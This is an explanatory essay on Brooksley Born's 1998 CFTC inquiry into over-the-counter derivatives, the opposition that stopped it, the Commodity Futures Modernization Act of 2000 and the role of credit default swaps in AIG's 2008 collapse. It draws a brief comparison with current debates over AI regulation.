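# Brooksley Born's Blocked Oversight of Derivatives as a Precedent for Dismissed AI Warnings

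## The derivatives market and what Born asked in 1998

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked the public whether the private market in derivatives needed more oversight. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opposed her, and Congress stopped her agency from acting. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people concluded that she had been right. Some advocates of AI regulation now cite her as an official who warned in time but was overruled by a profitable industry and its allies in government.

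Frank Partnoy, a law professor and former investment banker, called Born "entirely vindicated" in Stanford Magazine's *Prophet and Loss*. But what she issued in 1998 was a set of technical questions about exemptions from a commodities statute. Understanding them requires knowing what a swap is and why anyone doubted that swaps were legal.

### Swaps and notional amounts

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or the price of corn. Some derivatives, especially futures, are standardized and trade on exchanges, and a clearing house guarantees each side against the other's default. The two parties to an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative negotiate the terms privately, and each takes the risk that the other will not pay. The most common OTC derivative is the swap, in which the parties exchange payments calculated on an agreed sum,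 called the notional amount.

Suppose a company has borrowed $100 million at a floating rate and fears that rates will rise. It agrees with a bank to pay a fixed 5% a year on a notional $100 million and to receive the floating rate on the same sum. The floating rate then rises to 6%. For that year the company owes $5 million and the bank owes $6 million, so the bank pays the company the $1 million difference. This covers the extra interest on the company's loan. If the rate had fallen to 4% instead, the company would have paid the bank $1 million. The two sides never exchange the $100 million, and Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, a background paper for Congress, calls such a principal "imaginary".

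Market statistics nonetheless record this swap as $100 million. One year's payment understates the exposure because the contract may have years to run. With four years left and the rate expected to stay at 6%, the company would lose a claim worth a little under $4 million if the bank failed. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, similarly measured exposure as the cost of replacing all outstanding contracts at current prices. GAO's *OTC Derivatives* (1997) gives $328 billion for US firms in March 1995, about 3% of a notional $11 trillion.

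Notional totals are a better guide to growth. According to GAO's *The Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the world total was an estimated $69.9 trillion in June 1998, compared with $47.5 trillion in March 1995, though the two estimates used different methods. A low market value also does not limit losses, because derivatives let traders take large positions with little money. In Jickling's example, a trader controls $11,000 worth of corn with a deposit of about $500, so a 10% price move against the trader costs more than twice the deposit. The business was also concentrated. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994) counted 15 major US dealers with extensive links to one another and warned that the sudden failure of any of them could disrupt the markets.

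### Why a swap might be void

When Congress created the CFTC in 1974, it gave the agency exclusive jurisdiction over futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. With some exceptions, futures had to trade on an exchange the agency supervised, and a future made anywhere else was illegal and so unenforceable. Congress also widened the legal meaning of "commodity" from a list of physical products to almost anything on which futures might trade. At the Treasury's request, it excluded most private dealing in foreign currency and government securities from the law.

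The Commodity Exchange Act did not define a futures contract, so the courts did, in cases that had nothing to do with swaps, which hardly existed at the time. *From bombs to boons* (Lockwood, 2020), a history of how regulators thought about derivatives, traces the first large swap to a 1981 deal between IBM and the World Bank. Banks and securities firms built the market over the following decade, and the CFTC did not try to regulate it. But swaps served much the same economic purpose as futures, and a court might have classified them as futures.

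In the example above, the bank owes the company $1 million. If a judge ruled that the swap was an off-exchange future, the contract would be void and the bank could keep its money. Any party losing money on a swap therefore had a motive to argue this in court. Dealers wanted "legal certainty," their term for assurance that courts would enforce their contracts.

The CFTC tried to provide legal certainty in 1989 with a policy statement that it would not regulate certain swaps as futures. But as GAO pointed out, a party to a swap could still ask a court to invalidate the contract. In 1990 a federal court in New York ruled that one kind of private contract, for Brent crude oil, was a future. Congress then passed the Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992, which let the CFTC exempt contracts from nearly all of the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute governing futures, without first deciding whether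 they were futures. In his signing statement, which Lockwood reproduces, President George H. W. Bush wrote that the new power would remove a "cloud of legal uncertainty" from swaps.

The agency used the power in January 1993 and backdated the exemption to 1974. A swap qualified if it met four conditions:

- Both parties were eligible, which meant banks, insurers, companies above a minimum size, governments, or individuals with more than $10 million in assets.
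- The swap did not belong to a class of interchangeable contracts with standardized economic terms.
- The creditworthiness of the parties mattered to the deal, which ruled out a clearing house that took over the risk of default.
- The parties did not trade the swap on an exchange-like facility.

The CFTC kept its powers against fraud and manipulation.

Some legal doubt remained, especially about swaps on shares and corporate debt. The Shad-Johnson Accord, a 1982 agreement between the SEC and the CFTC that had become law, banned futures on individual companies' securities, and Congress did not let the CFTC grant exemptions from that ban. If a court decided that a share swap was a future, the 1993 exemption would not protect it, so dealers in such swaps relied on the 1989 policy statement. *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) lists credit swaps among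 the contracts in this position. The report came from the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

The CFTC's power over fraud added to the legal uncertainty. It covered swaps only if they were futures or commodity options, so the agency could hardly claim authority over fraud in a share swap without implying that the swap was illegal. Meanwhile, the market was moving away from the terms of the exemption. By 2000, in Jickling's judgment, financial swaps as a whole met only the condition about eligible parties. However, an industry association told GAO in 1999 that no court had yet found a swap to be a future. The risk of such a ruling was remote, but it applied to contracts with a notional value in the trillions.

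### The losses of the mid-1990s

Born took over the CFTC in 1996, after several users of derivatives had lost large sums. The best-known cases involved one dealer, Bankers Trust of New York. Its client Gibson Greetings, a greeting-card maker, lost $23 million on derivatives, according to American Banker's *Ex-BT Salesman Fined $50,000 in Gibson Case*. Gibson had earned $25.9 million the previous year. The SEC found that a salesman had given Gibson valuations that significantly understated its losses, and that Gibson, unaware of its real position, kept buying. The bank's securities unit agreed to pay $10 million in penalties, according to American Banker's *Bankers Trust subsidiary agrees to pay $10 million in SEC-CFTC settlement*. Derivatives had brought in $231 million, or 45% of the bank's profit, in the first three quarters of 1994 (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

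Procter & Gamble, a far larger client, sued Bankers Trust for fraud and racketeering. The Federal Reserve Board (1999) later charged that a trader at the bank had defrauded two more clients, Adimitra and Dharmala, which together lost over $100 million in 1994. Orange County, California, went bankrupt partly because of OTC derivatives.

GAO had meanwhile collected 360 cases of substantial losses by users of complex financial products. It found concerns about sales practices in 209 of them (58%), with losses of about $3.2 billion. However, these figures cover mortgage-backed securities and structured notes (debt whose payments follow a formula) as well as OTC derivatives. In GAO's survey of a broad range of US organizations, only 2% of those that had used ordinary OTC derivatives were dissatisfied with their dealers. A GAO letter of December 1997 with the same main title, *OTC Derivatives*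 (1997), reviewed 13 lawsuits over sales practices, six of which concerned Bankers Trust. When GAO checked on its recommendations, it noted that few new disputes had followed. The losses were a fair reason to look into how dealers treated their customers, but they were weak evidence of a spreading problem in 1998.

Born described a wider worry to Stanford Magazine: "No regulator knew what was happening." She and her staff suspected that the industry was stretching the 1993 exemption. Daniel Waldman, her general counsel, recalled that the exposures were very big and that outsiders knew little about the real risks. Both spoke after the 2008 crash, so the 1998 text is better evidence of what the agency put on the record at the time.

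### The concept release

The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) was a concept release, a document in which an agency asks the public questions before it proposes any rule. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on May 12, and the public had until July 13 to comment. Three of the four commissioners, including Born, voted for it. The fourth, Barbara Pedersen Holum, agreed that the exemptions deserved a review but dissented because the release explored kinds of regulation that might not suit an OTC market.

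The commission's main reason was that the market had changed since 1993. Volume had grown, less sophisticated users had arrived, some swaps had become standardized, and firms were proposing systems for central trading and clearing. The commission also pointed to losses, which had reached pension funds and school districts. It cited a survey by the dealers' trade association showing that interest rate swaps, currency swaps and interest rate options had a notional value of $28.7 trillion in mid-1997, up 154% from the end of 1994. Applying GAO's 3%, the CFTC estimated their market value at just over $860 billion, so readers of the release could see in dollars how far the notional amount overstated the market's value.

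The commission asked 75 numbered questions, and the largest group, 28, dealt with which contracts should qualify for exemption. Several of these pointed towards looser rules. The commission asked whether it should extend the exemption to interchangeable swaps, whether current restrictions were holding the market back, and how it could promote legal certainty. Twelve of the 28 concerned hybrid instruments, which are securities or bank deposits with a futures-like or option-like component. Staff had come across a note that seemed to be exempt even though its buyer could lose the entire investment if a commodity index fell.

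Eight questions concerned clearing. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a contract, so that one firm's default does not fall directly on its trading partner, but this concentrates the risk in a single institution. The 1993 exemption did not cover cleared swaps. The CFTC asked whether to permit clearing, for which products, and with what membership standards and safeguards. It raised similar questions about trading facilities.

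The commission was tentative about regulating dealers. It asked whether they should register or merely notify the agency of their business, and it conceded that checks on their fitness might add little where large institutions dealt with one another. It imposed no capital requirements, which set how much of their own money dealers must hold against losses, and said such requirements "may be unnecessary". It asked three questions about capital and five about dealers' internal controls.

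Thirteen questions were about sales practices. They included whether the swap market had seen significant fraud or abuse since 1993, and whether senior managers should have to approve complex or highly leveraged deals. Others were about whether dealers should disclose risks, explain their pricing, and send customers regular reports on what their positions were worth. The questions reflected a disagreement that GAO had found. About half of the users of OTC derivatives believed that their dealer owed them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to look after their interests, in at least some transactions, while guidance from two dealer groups treated the parties as dealing at arm's length unless they agreed otherwise.

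Record-keeping and reporting got one question each. The CFTC required no reports on OTC derivatives, but according to a footnote, a group of large securities firms voluntarily sent it quarterly figures, including each firm's 20 largest exposures with the names removed. Born's later recollection that there was "no reporting to anybody" is too strong, although a voluntary scheme among a few firms left the CFTC without data on much of the market. The last five questions were about how far the industry could regulate itself and how the CFTC should coordinate with other regulators.

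The release proposed no rule. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and was open to easing restrictions as well as adding safeguards. It promised another round of comment before adopting any new restriction, which would apply "prospectively only". The release did not change the legal status of existing instruments, and firms could still rely on every exemption and policy statement then in force. The CFTC expected to defer to other regulators where their standards were already adequate.

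These promises bound the agency, but they did not settle whether a given swap had met the 1993 conditions. In giving its reasons, the commission had observed that some swaps were now highly standardized, and the exemption did not cover swaps that were standardized and interchangeable. The President's Working Group later reported that some firms took this remark to cast doubt on how far the exemption extended. The report is hardly neutral, since three of the group's four members led bodies that had opposed Born, but its limited legal point is sound. The other regulators began stressing that point within hours of the release.

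The text does not mention credit derivatives by name. The CFTC listed interest rates, exchange rates, commodity prices and equity prices as the risks that users wanted to manage, but not the risk that a borrower defaults. Credit default swaps, in which one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if a named debt defaults, would later be central to the arguments about 2008. A general rule on reporting or capital might still have covered these swaps, though the CFTC would have faced the Shad-Johnson ban for any swap on a company's bonds.

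The commission mentioned systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure brings down others, only in passing. It came up in the discussions of clearing and of capital, where the commission also noted that capital rules might restrain excessive leverage and give early warning of trouble. The fullest statement, in footnote 86 to a passage on what dealers should disclose to customers, repeats a list of dangers from a 1993 CFTC report: the market's complexity, the concentration of dealing in a few large firms, the lack of transparency, and systemic risk. Others had warned of these dangers more forcefully. In a 1992 speech that Lockwood quotes at length, Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told the state's bankers to take "a very, very hard look" at such business and added, "I hope this sounds like a warning, because it is."

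## How the inquiry was stopped, 1998 to 2000

The other regulators opposed Born before she had published anything. Most accounts of those first months come from interviews that she and her staff gave after the 2008 crash, when she was already seen as a hero. Accounts of events from May 7, 1998 onwards can be checked against statements, testimony and draft bills.

### What people recalled after 2008

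Born had lunch with Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, at the Fed in 1996, soon after her appointment. She told Stanford Magazine that he predicted they would never agree about fraud because he saw no need for a law against it. In a second version, which The Baseline Scenario's *I Have 13 Bankers in My Office* (2009) quotes from a press account, he reasoned that customers would notice a dishonest floor broker and take their business elsewhere. Greenspan denied the remark, saying it contradicted a view he had held for decades. His testimony to the House was milder but leaned the same way. In *The regulation of OTC derivatives*, Greenspan (1998) said that professionals cheated by a dealer could get redress under ordinary contract law, and that a dealer's fear for its reputation was "a far more powerful incentive" than the threat of damages.

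The other famous scene is a telephone call from Lawrence Summers, then deputy secretary of the Treasury. The most vivid version comes from Michael Greenberger, who directed the CFTC's Division of Trading and Markets from 1997 to 1999, according to Frontline's *Michael Greenberger*. In PBS's *The Warning* (2009), he recalled walking into Born's office as she hung up, pale. He said she told him that Summers had 13 bankers in his office who said she would cause the worst financial crisis since the Second World War, and that Summers wanted her to stop. Greenberger did not hear the call himself. In Born's own, milder account in Stanford Magazine, Summers complained about the proposal and mentioned that industry lobbyists were giving him trouble. Later retellings are more dramatic. In Common Dreams' *Failing Up to the Fed* (2013), Summers yells, and Born has "plans" to impose reporting requirements,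 although her release only asked about them. Summers probably passed on the industry's complaints, but his exact words are uncertain.

Born also described a meeting of the President's Working Group at the Treasury on April 21, 1998. Treasury secretary Robert Rubin told her that the CFTC had no jurisdiction over swaps. She asked for the legal analysis and, she says, never received it. Greenspan argued that even asking questions would drive business abroad. This recollection is easier to trust because both men's agencies soon made the same arguments in public.

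### The joint statement and the proposed standstill

The CFTC published its release on May 7. Within hours, Rubin, Greenspan and SEC chair Arthur Levitt responded with a five-sentence joint statement (Treasury Department, 1998). They expressed "grave concerns" about the release, seriously questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction, cited reports that the release might increase legal uncertainty about some derivatives, and said they were prepared to seek legislation. The same day, Greenspan told CNBC that nobody would know how vulnerable the derivatives market was "until we have it really tested," a remark Born later quoted to Congress.

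The three officials sent Congress a bill on June 5. It would have stopped the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps, given temporary legal protection to swaps on company securities, and required the Working Group to study the market and report within a year. The House version went further. Born (1998), in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market*, objected that her agency would need the Treasury secretary's permission even to propose a rule or an enforcement action on swaps. She also complained that the freeze on new rules applied only to the CFTC, so the SEC could still finish the rules for derivatives dealers it had proposed in December 1997.

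Born also had a good point about the study. In March 1998 Rubin had written to Congress on the Working Group's behalf, declining GAO's suggestion that it study sales practices. He wrote that the group had no budget and that each agency would "continue to decide its appropriate role." Three months later he proposed that the same group do a much larger study while the CFTC, one of its members, waited.

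On July 24, the day of the House hearing, the CFTC promised not to propose new swap rules before Congress reconvened in 1999, except in an emergency. In his July 30 *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry*, Summers acknowledged that the promise had improved the situation, but he wanted further reassurance about the legal status of swaps.

### The opponents' case and Born's replies

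The opponents' strongest objection was legal, and Hawke, the Treasury's under secretary for domestic finance, presented it to the House. If the CFTC had jurisdiction over swaps, then swaps had to be futures, and the Shad-Johnson ban might void existing swaps on shares and some credit derivatives. On this view, even a list of questions did harm, because asking how the CFTC should regulate swaps implied that it could. Hawke said regulators had let the market grow for a decade by leaving open whether the CFTC could regulate swaps.

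Born answered that the CFTC had always had jurisdiction over futures and options, wherever they were traded. She quoted a 1994 letter in which the Working Group itself told Congress that the CFTC could always revisit its exemptions for OTC derivatives and add conditions. The letter embarrassed the Treasury, whose secretary had sent it, but it did not show that any particular swap was a future.

On existing contracts, Born repeated the release's assurances and argued that outdated rules themselves created uncertainty, since a swap that no longer met the 1993 conditions was already at risk. Her answer was weakest on swaps on company securities, where it would not have reassured dealers who held them. She opposed the Treasury's temporary protection for these swaps because it would "retroactively legalize" contracts forbidden since 1982.

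Greenspan argued on economic grounds that the Commodity Exchange Act existed to prevent manipulation and protect small investors, and that neither purpose applied to over-the-counter derivatives. A trader might corner a grain harvest, whose size is fixed until the next season, but not the market for dollars or government debt, he said. The parties to swaps were professionals who checked each other's credit, limited their exposure, took collateral and insisted on highly rated dealers. He had "no doubt" that derivatives losses would "mushroom" in the next serious downturn, but he saw no reason to question the market's underlying stability. He gave the Senate nearly the same text six days later, in *The Commodity Exchange Act and OTC derivatives* (1998).

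Born replied in her own Senate testimony, also titled *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998). She said the Commodity Exchange Act was no longer a grain law, since financial contracts made up almost 75% of exchange-traded futures and options. Its rules also served to control systemic risk, make prices visible and keep unfit firms out of the business. She accepted that customized swaps between sophisticated, well-capitalized parties might need less regulation, but she was concerned about swaps that became standardized, passed through a clearing house or reached a broader public. She added that losses also reached people outside the market, because many Americans had money in the pension funds, mutual funds and local governments that used swaps. She also cited a press report that J.P. Morgan, a leading dealer, had $659 million in nonperforming assets, 90% of them defaults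 by Asian derivatives counterparties.

The opponents thought regulators should supervise the dealers, not the contracts. Greenspan made an exception to his general objection for "safety and soundness" regulation of dealers, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (1998), which supervises national banks, told the House that it saw no need for significant changes. This approach made sense for banks, whose examiners could look at the whole business instead of one type of contract. But some dealers were securities firms, and Jickling explains that these firms tended to put their swaps business in unregulated affiliates, where the SEC had very little authority. Born cited GAO's estimate that SEC jurisdiction covered about 1.4% of the instruments in the OTC market. She warned that if Congress restrained the CFTC, no other federal regulator could act in an emergency in the parts of the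 market under the CFTC's sole jurisdiction.

The last argument was that business would move abroad. Summers told the Senate that small differences in national regulation had shaped financial centers for generations, and that the United States should not lightly give up an early lead. He cited only secondhand reports that dealers had stopped offering some products to agricultural companies, that large corporations were delaying derivatives on their own stock, and that a software company had chosen Britain. Born replied that CFTC staff had found no disruption and that officials from the Treasury, the Fed and the SEC could not cite any at the House hearing. She did not believe that the market was "so fragile that mere governmental examination of it will cause dislocation."

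Born was right about the evidence, but the fear that business would move offshore had some basis. Britain had made OTC derivatives legally enforceable in 1986, as Lockwood notes, so London could offer the legal certainty that New York lacked. Hawke also quoted the dealers' trade association, which had told Congress that large parts of the US swap business went offshore when the CFTC considered acting a decade earlier.

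### Long-Term Capital Management and the October bar

Two months after the hearings, the market faced something like the test Greenspan had mentioned. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment pool for wealthy clients and institutions. It had bet that gaps between the prices of similar securities would narrow. After Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998, investors rushed into the safest assets and the gaps widened instead.

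According to the Working Group's April 1999 report on the fund, LTCM began 1998 with $4.8 billion of capital. By the end of August, losses had reduced that to $2.3 billion, and the fund held about $125 billion of assets, about 54 times its remaining capital. Its derivatives had a notional value of some $1.4 trillion. The New York Fed feared that a sudden default would make dozens of firms sell at once, so in September it brought LTCM's main creditors together, and 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion. Summers said in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview with Lawrence H. Summers* (2010) that no public money was involved "other than sandwich money."

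LTCM's near-collapse damaged the claim that sophisticated parties kept each other in check. The creditors who had allowed the fund's leverage were large, expert institutions of the kind Greenspan had praised in July. The case for CFTC regulation was less clear, because much of the fund's borrowing financed government bonds, and Congress had kept most private trading in those outside the CFTC's authority since 1974.

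The rescue of LTCM did not persuade Congress to let Born proceed. On September 30, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the chairs of the two agriculture committees asked the group for legislative recommendations. One of them, Senator Richard Lugar, later told the Senate Agriculture Committee that the request followed Russia's default, LTCM's near-collapse, and the CFTC's hints that it might regulate swaps unilaterally.

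Congress imposed the legal bar in October, in the agriculture section of a huge spending law. Until March 30, 1999, the CFTC could not propose or issue any rule, interpretation or policy statement that restricted or regulated swaps and hybrid instruments qualifying for its 1993 exemptions. This was much shorter than the standstill in the June bill, which would have lasted until Congress next renewed the agency's authorization. The CFTC had already promised to wait until Congress returned in January, so the law added less than three months. But it made the pause mandatory, and it covered nearly all of Born's remaining term.

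Born told Stanford Magazine that the bar at least relieved her and the commission of public responsibility for what was happening. When aides to President Clinton sounded her out about a second term, she said she was not interested. She left in June 1999.

### How the regulators came to agree

In November 1999 the Working Group, chaired by Summers, who was now Treasury secretary, recommended excluding most financial swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act. The Treasury Department (2000) later reminded Congress that the recommendations were unanimous. The CFTC, now led by Born's successor, William Rainer, had therefore signed them too.

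Institutional rivalry and lobbying partly explain why the inquiry was stopped. The CFTC was a small agency with a history in agricultural markets, and a lawyer who knew Born thought the other regulators saw her as trying to expand her territory. Daniel Waldman, her general counsel, remembered industry representatives "stomping their feet and pounding the tables" at conferences. When Born seemed unlikely to change her mind, the industry turned to the other regulators. Rubin called her approach strident. Born's friend Marna Tucker suspected sexism, which Greenspan denied.

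Lockwood offers a different kind of explanation, based on speeches, testimony and official reports, mostly from 1985 to 2007. Regulators knew by the early 1990s that derivatives could spread a crisis, but over the decade they came to see them mainly as tools for managing risk, which let firms pass unwanted risks to others more willing to bear them. Regulation that slowed the market then looked like a threat to stability as well as to profits. Lockwood stresses that she cannot tell from public statements what officials privately believed, and she does not offer a simple causal model. Still, her finding fits the 1998 testimony well, in which Born cited the market's growth as a reason to look at it again, while Greenspan took that growth as proof that users valued the protection derivatives gave them.

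### What the 2000 act did

In *Testimony of Lawrence H. Summers on the Commodity Futures Modernization Act* (2000), Summers called the resulting bill "an important step" in modernizing derivatives regulation. Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act (CFMA) in December 2000 as part of another large spending law. Dealers had worried since the 1980s about whether swaps were futures, and the act made the question irrelevant for most swaps.

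How the act applied depended on who was trading, what they were trading and where. Its main category of permitted traders, "eligible contract participants," included banks, insurers, investment funds, companies with more than $10 million in assets and wealthy individuals.

| Type of contract | What the CFMA changed | What oversight remained |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps on interest rates, currencies, credit and other financial measures | Excluded them from the Commodity Exchange Act if eligible parties traded them privately | Supervision of dealers that were banks; ordinary contract and fraud law |
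| Swaps based on the price or value of securities | Excluded them from CFTC regulation, and barred the SEC from requiring registration or writing preventive rules on reporting and record-keeping | SEC cases against fraud, manipulation and insider trading |
| Energy and metals contracts | Excluded individually negotiated swaps, and exempted other private deals and some electronic trading from most of the act | For exempted contracts, CFTC powers against manipulation and, in some cases, fraud |
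| Swaps on farm products | Left them out of the new exclusion for swaps | The CFTC, under its existing exemptions |

The CFTC now had no authority over credit default swaps that eligible parties traded privately. The SEC could pursue fraud if a swap's terms depended on the price or value of a security, but it could not require routine reports that might reveal a dangerous position beforehand.

The energy provision went beyond what the regulators had agreed to. The Working Group had left commodities in finite supply out of its proposed exclusion because Greenspan's argument about manipulation applied less easily to them. Congress still exempted most private energy trading, including trading on certain electronic platforms open only to large commercial firms.

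Other provisions added or reorganized oversight. The act gave the CFTC clearer authority over currency futures sold to small investors, which the Treasury had requested in 1998. It replaced the ban on single-stock futures with joint regulation by the CFTC and the SEC. It also allowed clearing houses for swaps, supervised by a federal regulator, which answered one of Born's questions. But dealers did not have to use them, and Summers later described this framework to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission as "permissive."

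He also distinguished between regulating swaps and regulating the firms that traded them. The CFMA dealt mainly with the swaps. A 1999 proposal would have regulated the capital and risk-taking of dealers' derivatives affiliates, he said, but Congress was never prepared to act on it. The opponents had argued in 1998 that supervising dealers made it unnecessary to regulate their contracts, but Congress excluded the contracts without closing the gap in dealer supervision.

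The act also protected swaps from being declared void under state law. Many states had old laws against gambling and against "bucket shops," businesses that took bets on market prices without buying or selling anything. A swap can look like such a bet, since the parties exchange only the difference between two prices or rates. A losing party might therefore have escaped payment under state law even if the swap was valid under federal law. The CFMA overrode these laws for the swaps it excluded or exempted, but left states' general laws against fraud in place.

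Some writers now compare this preemption with the 2025 proposal for a moratorium on state AI laws. As Born pointed out in 1998, the Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992 had already displaced the same state laws for any contract covered by a CFTC exemption. A swap that fell outside the exemption also lost that protection. Relief from state law therefore depended on conditions that the CFTC set and could revise. For the swaps it excluded, the CFMA kept the relief but took away the CFTC's power to set conditions.

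The act left bank supervision and powers against fraud in place, but for most financial swaps, neither the CFTC nor the SEC could now require registration, capital or regular reports, the measures Born had asked about in 1998. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later summarized the act, in a passage that Common Dreams quotes, as a ban on federal and state regulation of OTC derivatives. That summary is close to accurate for the measures Born had asked about, but too broad for the law as a whole.

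## The 2008 crisis and the dispute over what oversight would have changed

The CFMA excluded many kinds of swaps, but the argument about 2008 mainly concerns credit default swaps. They were a minor product when Born asked her questions. *Credit Default Swaps and the Credit Crisis* (Stulz, 2009) cites an estimate of $180 billion in notional value for 1998, well under 1% of the OTC market. By June 2008 the figure was $57 trillion. Three months later, the government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG), which had sold swaps on mortgage debt.

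### How a swap can ruin its seller

Before the crisis, lenders sold home loans into large pools, and banks issued bonds against each pool. The lowest-ranked bonds took the first losses, which let the top-ranked ones earn a AAA rating. Banks also pooled lower-rated bonds and issued another layer of ranked debt against them, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Holders of this debt could insure it with credit default swaps.

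Suppose a bank holds $10 million of top-ranked CDO debt, and a seller agrees to insure it for 0.2% a year, or $20,000. Default seems remote, so the seller sets nothing aside. The seller must post collateral (cash that the bank holds as security) for any fall in the debt's price beyond 4%. House prices then drop and the debt falls to 90 cents on the dollar, a loss of $1 million, so the seller posts $600,000. A rating agency then downgrades the seller, which cancels the 4% allowance, and the seller owes another $400,000 although the debt's price has not moved. If the debt falls to 60 cents, the total collateral reaches $4 million, equal to 200 years of fees.

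The seller has to post collateral when the debt's price falls, even if the debt has not missed a payment. The bank returns the collateral if the price recovers, but the seller has to find the cash in the meantime, and a seller with a thousand such contracts has to find $4 billion. A home insurer can count on most houses not burning down in the same year, but defaults cluster in recessions, as Stulz points out, so selling more swaps does not spread the risk in the same way. If the seller fails, the bank keeps the collateral but loses its protection when replacing it costs most.

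### AIG

AIG, which had about $1 trillion in assets, sold credit default swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, break down the $527 billion outstanding at the end of 2007. About $379 billion covered corporate loans and prime mortgages, mainly for European banks that wanted to reduce the capital they had to hold, and AIG lost almost nothing on these. The trouble came from $78 billion of swaps on CDOs, many of them backed by mortgages. AIG started selling these in 2003 and decided to stop at the end of 2005.

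Its collateral terms varied by customer. Goldman Sachs had a 4% threshold and Société Générale an 8% one, as long as AIG kept a high credit rating. On September 15, 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, all three main rating agencies downgraded AIG. McDonald and Paulson give the collateral figures for its swaps on CDOs:

| Date in 2008 | Customers' demands | Posted by AIG | Shortfall |
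|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

AIG had about $9 billion in cash to meet these and other demands, according to *September 2008*, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's chapter on the rescue. On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. The government support available to the company eventually reached $182.3 billion.

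AIG also lost money by lending out bonds that belonged to its life insurance companies. It took cash as security and invested much of that cash in mortgage-related debt. The lending peaked at $88.4 billion in 2007. Borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash at short notice, and in the second half of September 2008 they demanded $24 billion. AIG lost about $21 billion on this lending in 2008, compared with $28.6 billion on its credit default swaps. McDonald and Paulson calculate that without the rescue, eight of AIG's eleven largest life insurers would have ended the year with negative capital.

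### The case that the CFMA mattered

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in 2009 to explain the crisis. Born was one of the six members, out of ten, who endorsed its 2011 report, so the report does not independently confirm her views. The commission called the CFMA "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis." It argued that credit default swaps reassured investors and so helped finance risky mortgages. Swaps also made possible "synthetic" CDOs, bets on mortgage debt that the investors did not own, so several investors could lose money on the same loans. When the panic came, nobody could tell which firms would suffer if another failed. A month before Lehman collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives had created.

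In a passage reprinted by Insurance Journal (2011), the commission concluded that the CFMA had effectively eliminated capital and margin requirements that "would have lessened the likelihood of AIG's failure." This overstates what the act repealed. The CFTC had no capital rule for exempt swaps in 2000, so Congress removed only the power to write one.

The commission also argued that if state regulators had been free to treat the swaps as insurance, they would have made AIG hold reserves and stopped it from promising to post collateral. That might well have saved AIG, but Born had not suggested treating swaps as insurance in 1998. The state laws that the CFMA expressly overrode were about gambling and bucket shops.

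Born (2011), in *Deregulation*, writes that the OTC market grew more than sevenfold in the seven and a half years to June 2008, when it peaked at a notional $672.6 trillion. That implies about $95 trillion at the end of 2000. The market had been expanding quickly before the act, and credit default swaps made up only about 8% of the peak, so the growth does not show that the act caused the crisis. Born also blames other regulatory failures. Only one of the article's four main parts is about derivatives, and the others cover the Federal Reserve's refusal to set mortgage standards, the SEC's failure to check what investors were told about mortgage securities, and weak supervision of banks and investment banks.

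Lynn Stout, a law professor at UCLA, made a broader claim in *Why re-regulating derivatives can prevent another disaster* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2009). She argued that courts had traditionally enforced derivatives used for hedging but treated purely speculative ones as wagers and refused to enforce them, so speculators had little reason to trade. In Stout's view, the CFMA removed this limit, and the crisis would not have happened if Congress had left it in place.

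Her argument works better for synthetic CDOs than for AIG. Banks around the world held debt that AIG insured, so many of its contracts were hedges for the customers and would have remained enforceable. Congress had also begun to remove the limit with its 1992 act, but that act did not reliably cover credit swaps on companies' securities, so the CFMA made more of a difference for those swaps.

### The case that other causes did most of the damage

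The four other commissioners dissented. Three of them complained in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* (Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, 2011) that the majority had listed everything that went wrong without working out what was essential. They noted that Britain, Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles, and that banks failed in countries with stricter regulation than the United States. An American law on swaps can hardly have caused all of those bubbles and failures. But the comparison is weaker evidence about how the losses spread, because European banks were among AIG's main customers.

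In the dissenters' account, cheap credit from abroad inflated house prices, and large firms made the same bet on housing with very little capital of their own. Some had $35 of assets for every $1 of capital, so a 3% loss would make them insolvent. Many of these firms also depended on loans they had to renew every day. By Born's figures, Bear Stearns, an investment bank that had to be sold in an emergency in March 2008, was borrowing $70 billion overnight at the end of 2007 with $11.8 billion of equity. When one money market fund lost money on Lehman's debt, investors pulled $300 billion out of similar funds within a week.

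Hennessey and colleagues found that non-credit derivatives, which made up more than 90% of the OTC market, played no meaningful part in the crisis. They were less dismissive of credit default swaps. Their ten essential causes included the fear that one firm's failure would bring down others, and they wrote that officials rescued AIG because it had sold so many swaps to large financial firms.

The fourth dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy. Institutional Economics' *Credit Default Swap Myths* quotes him asking why the government would have rescued Bear Stearns because of its swaps and then let Lehman fail.

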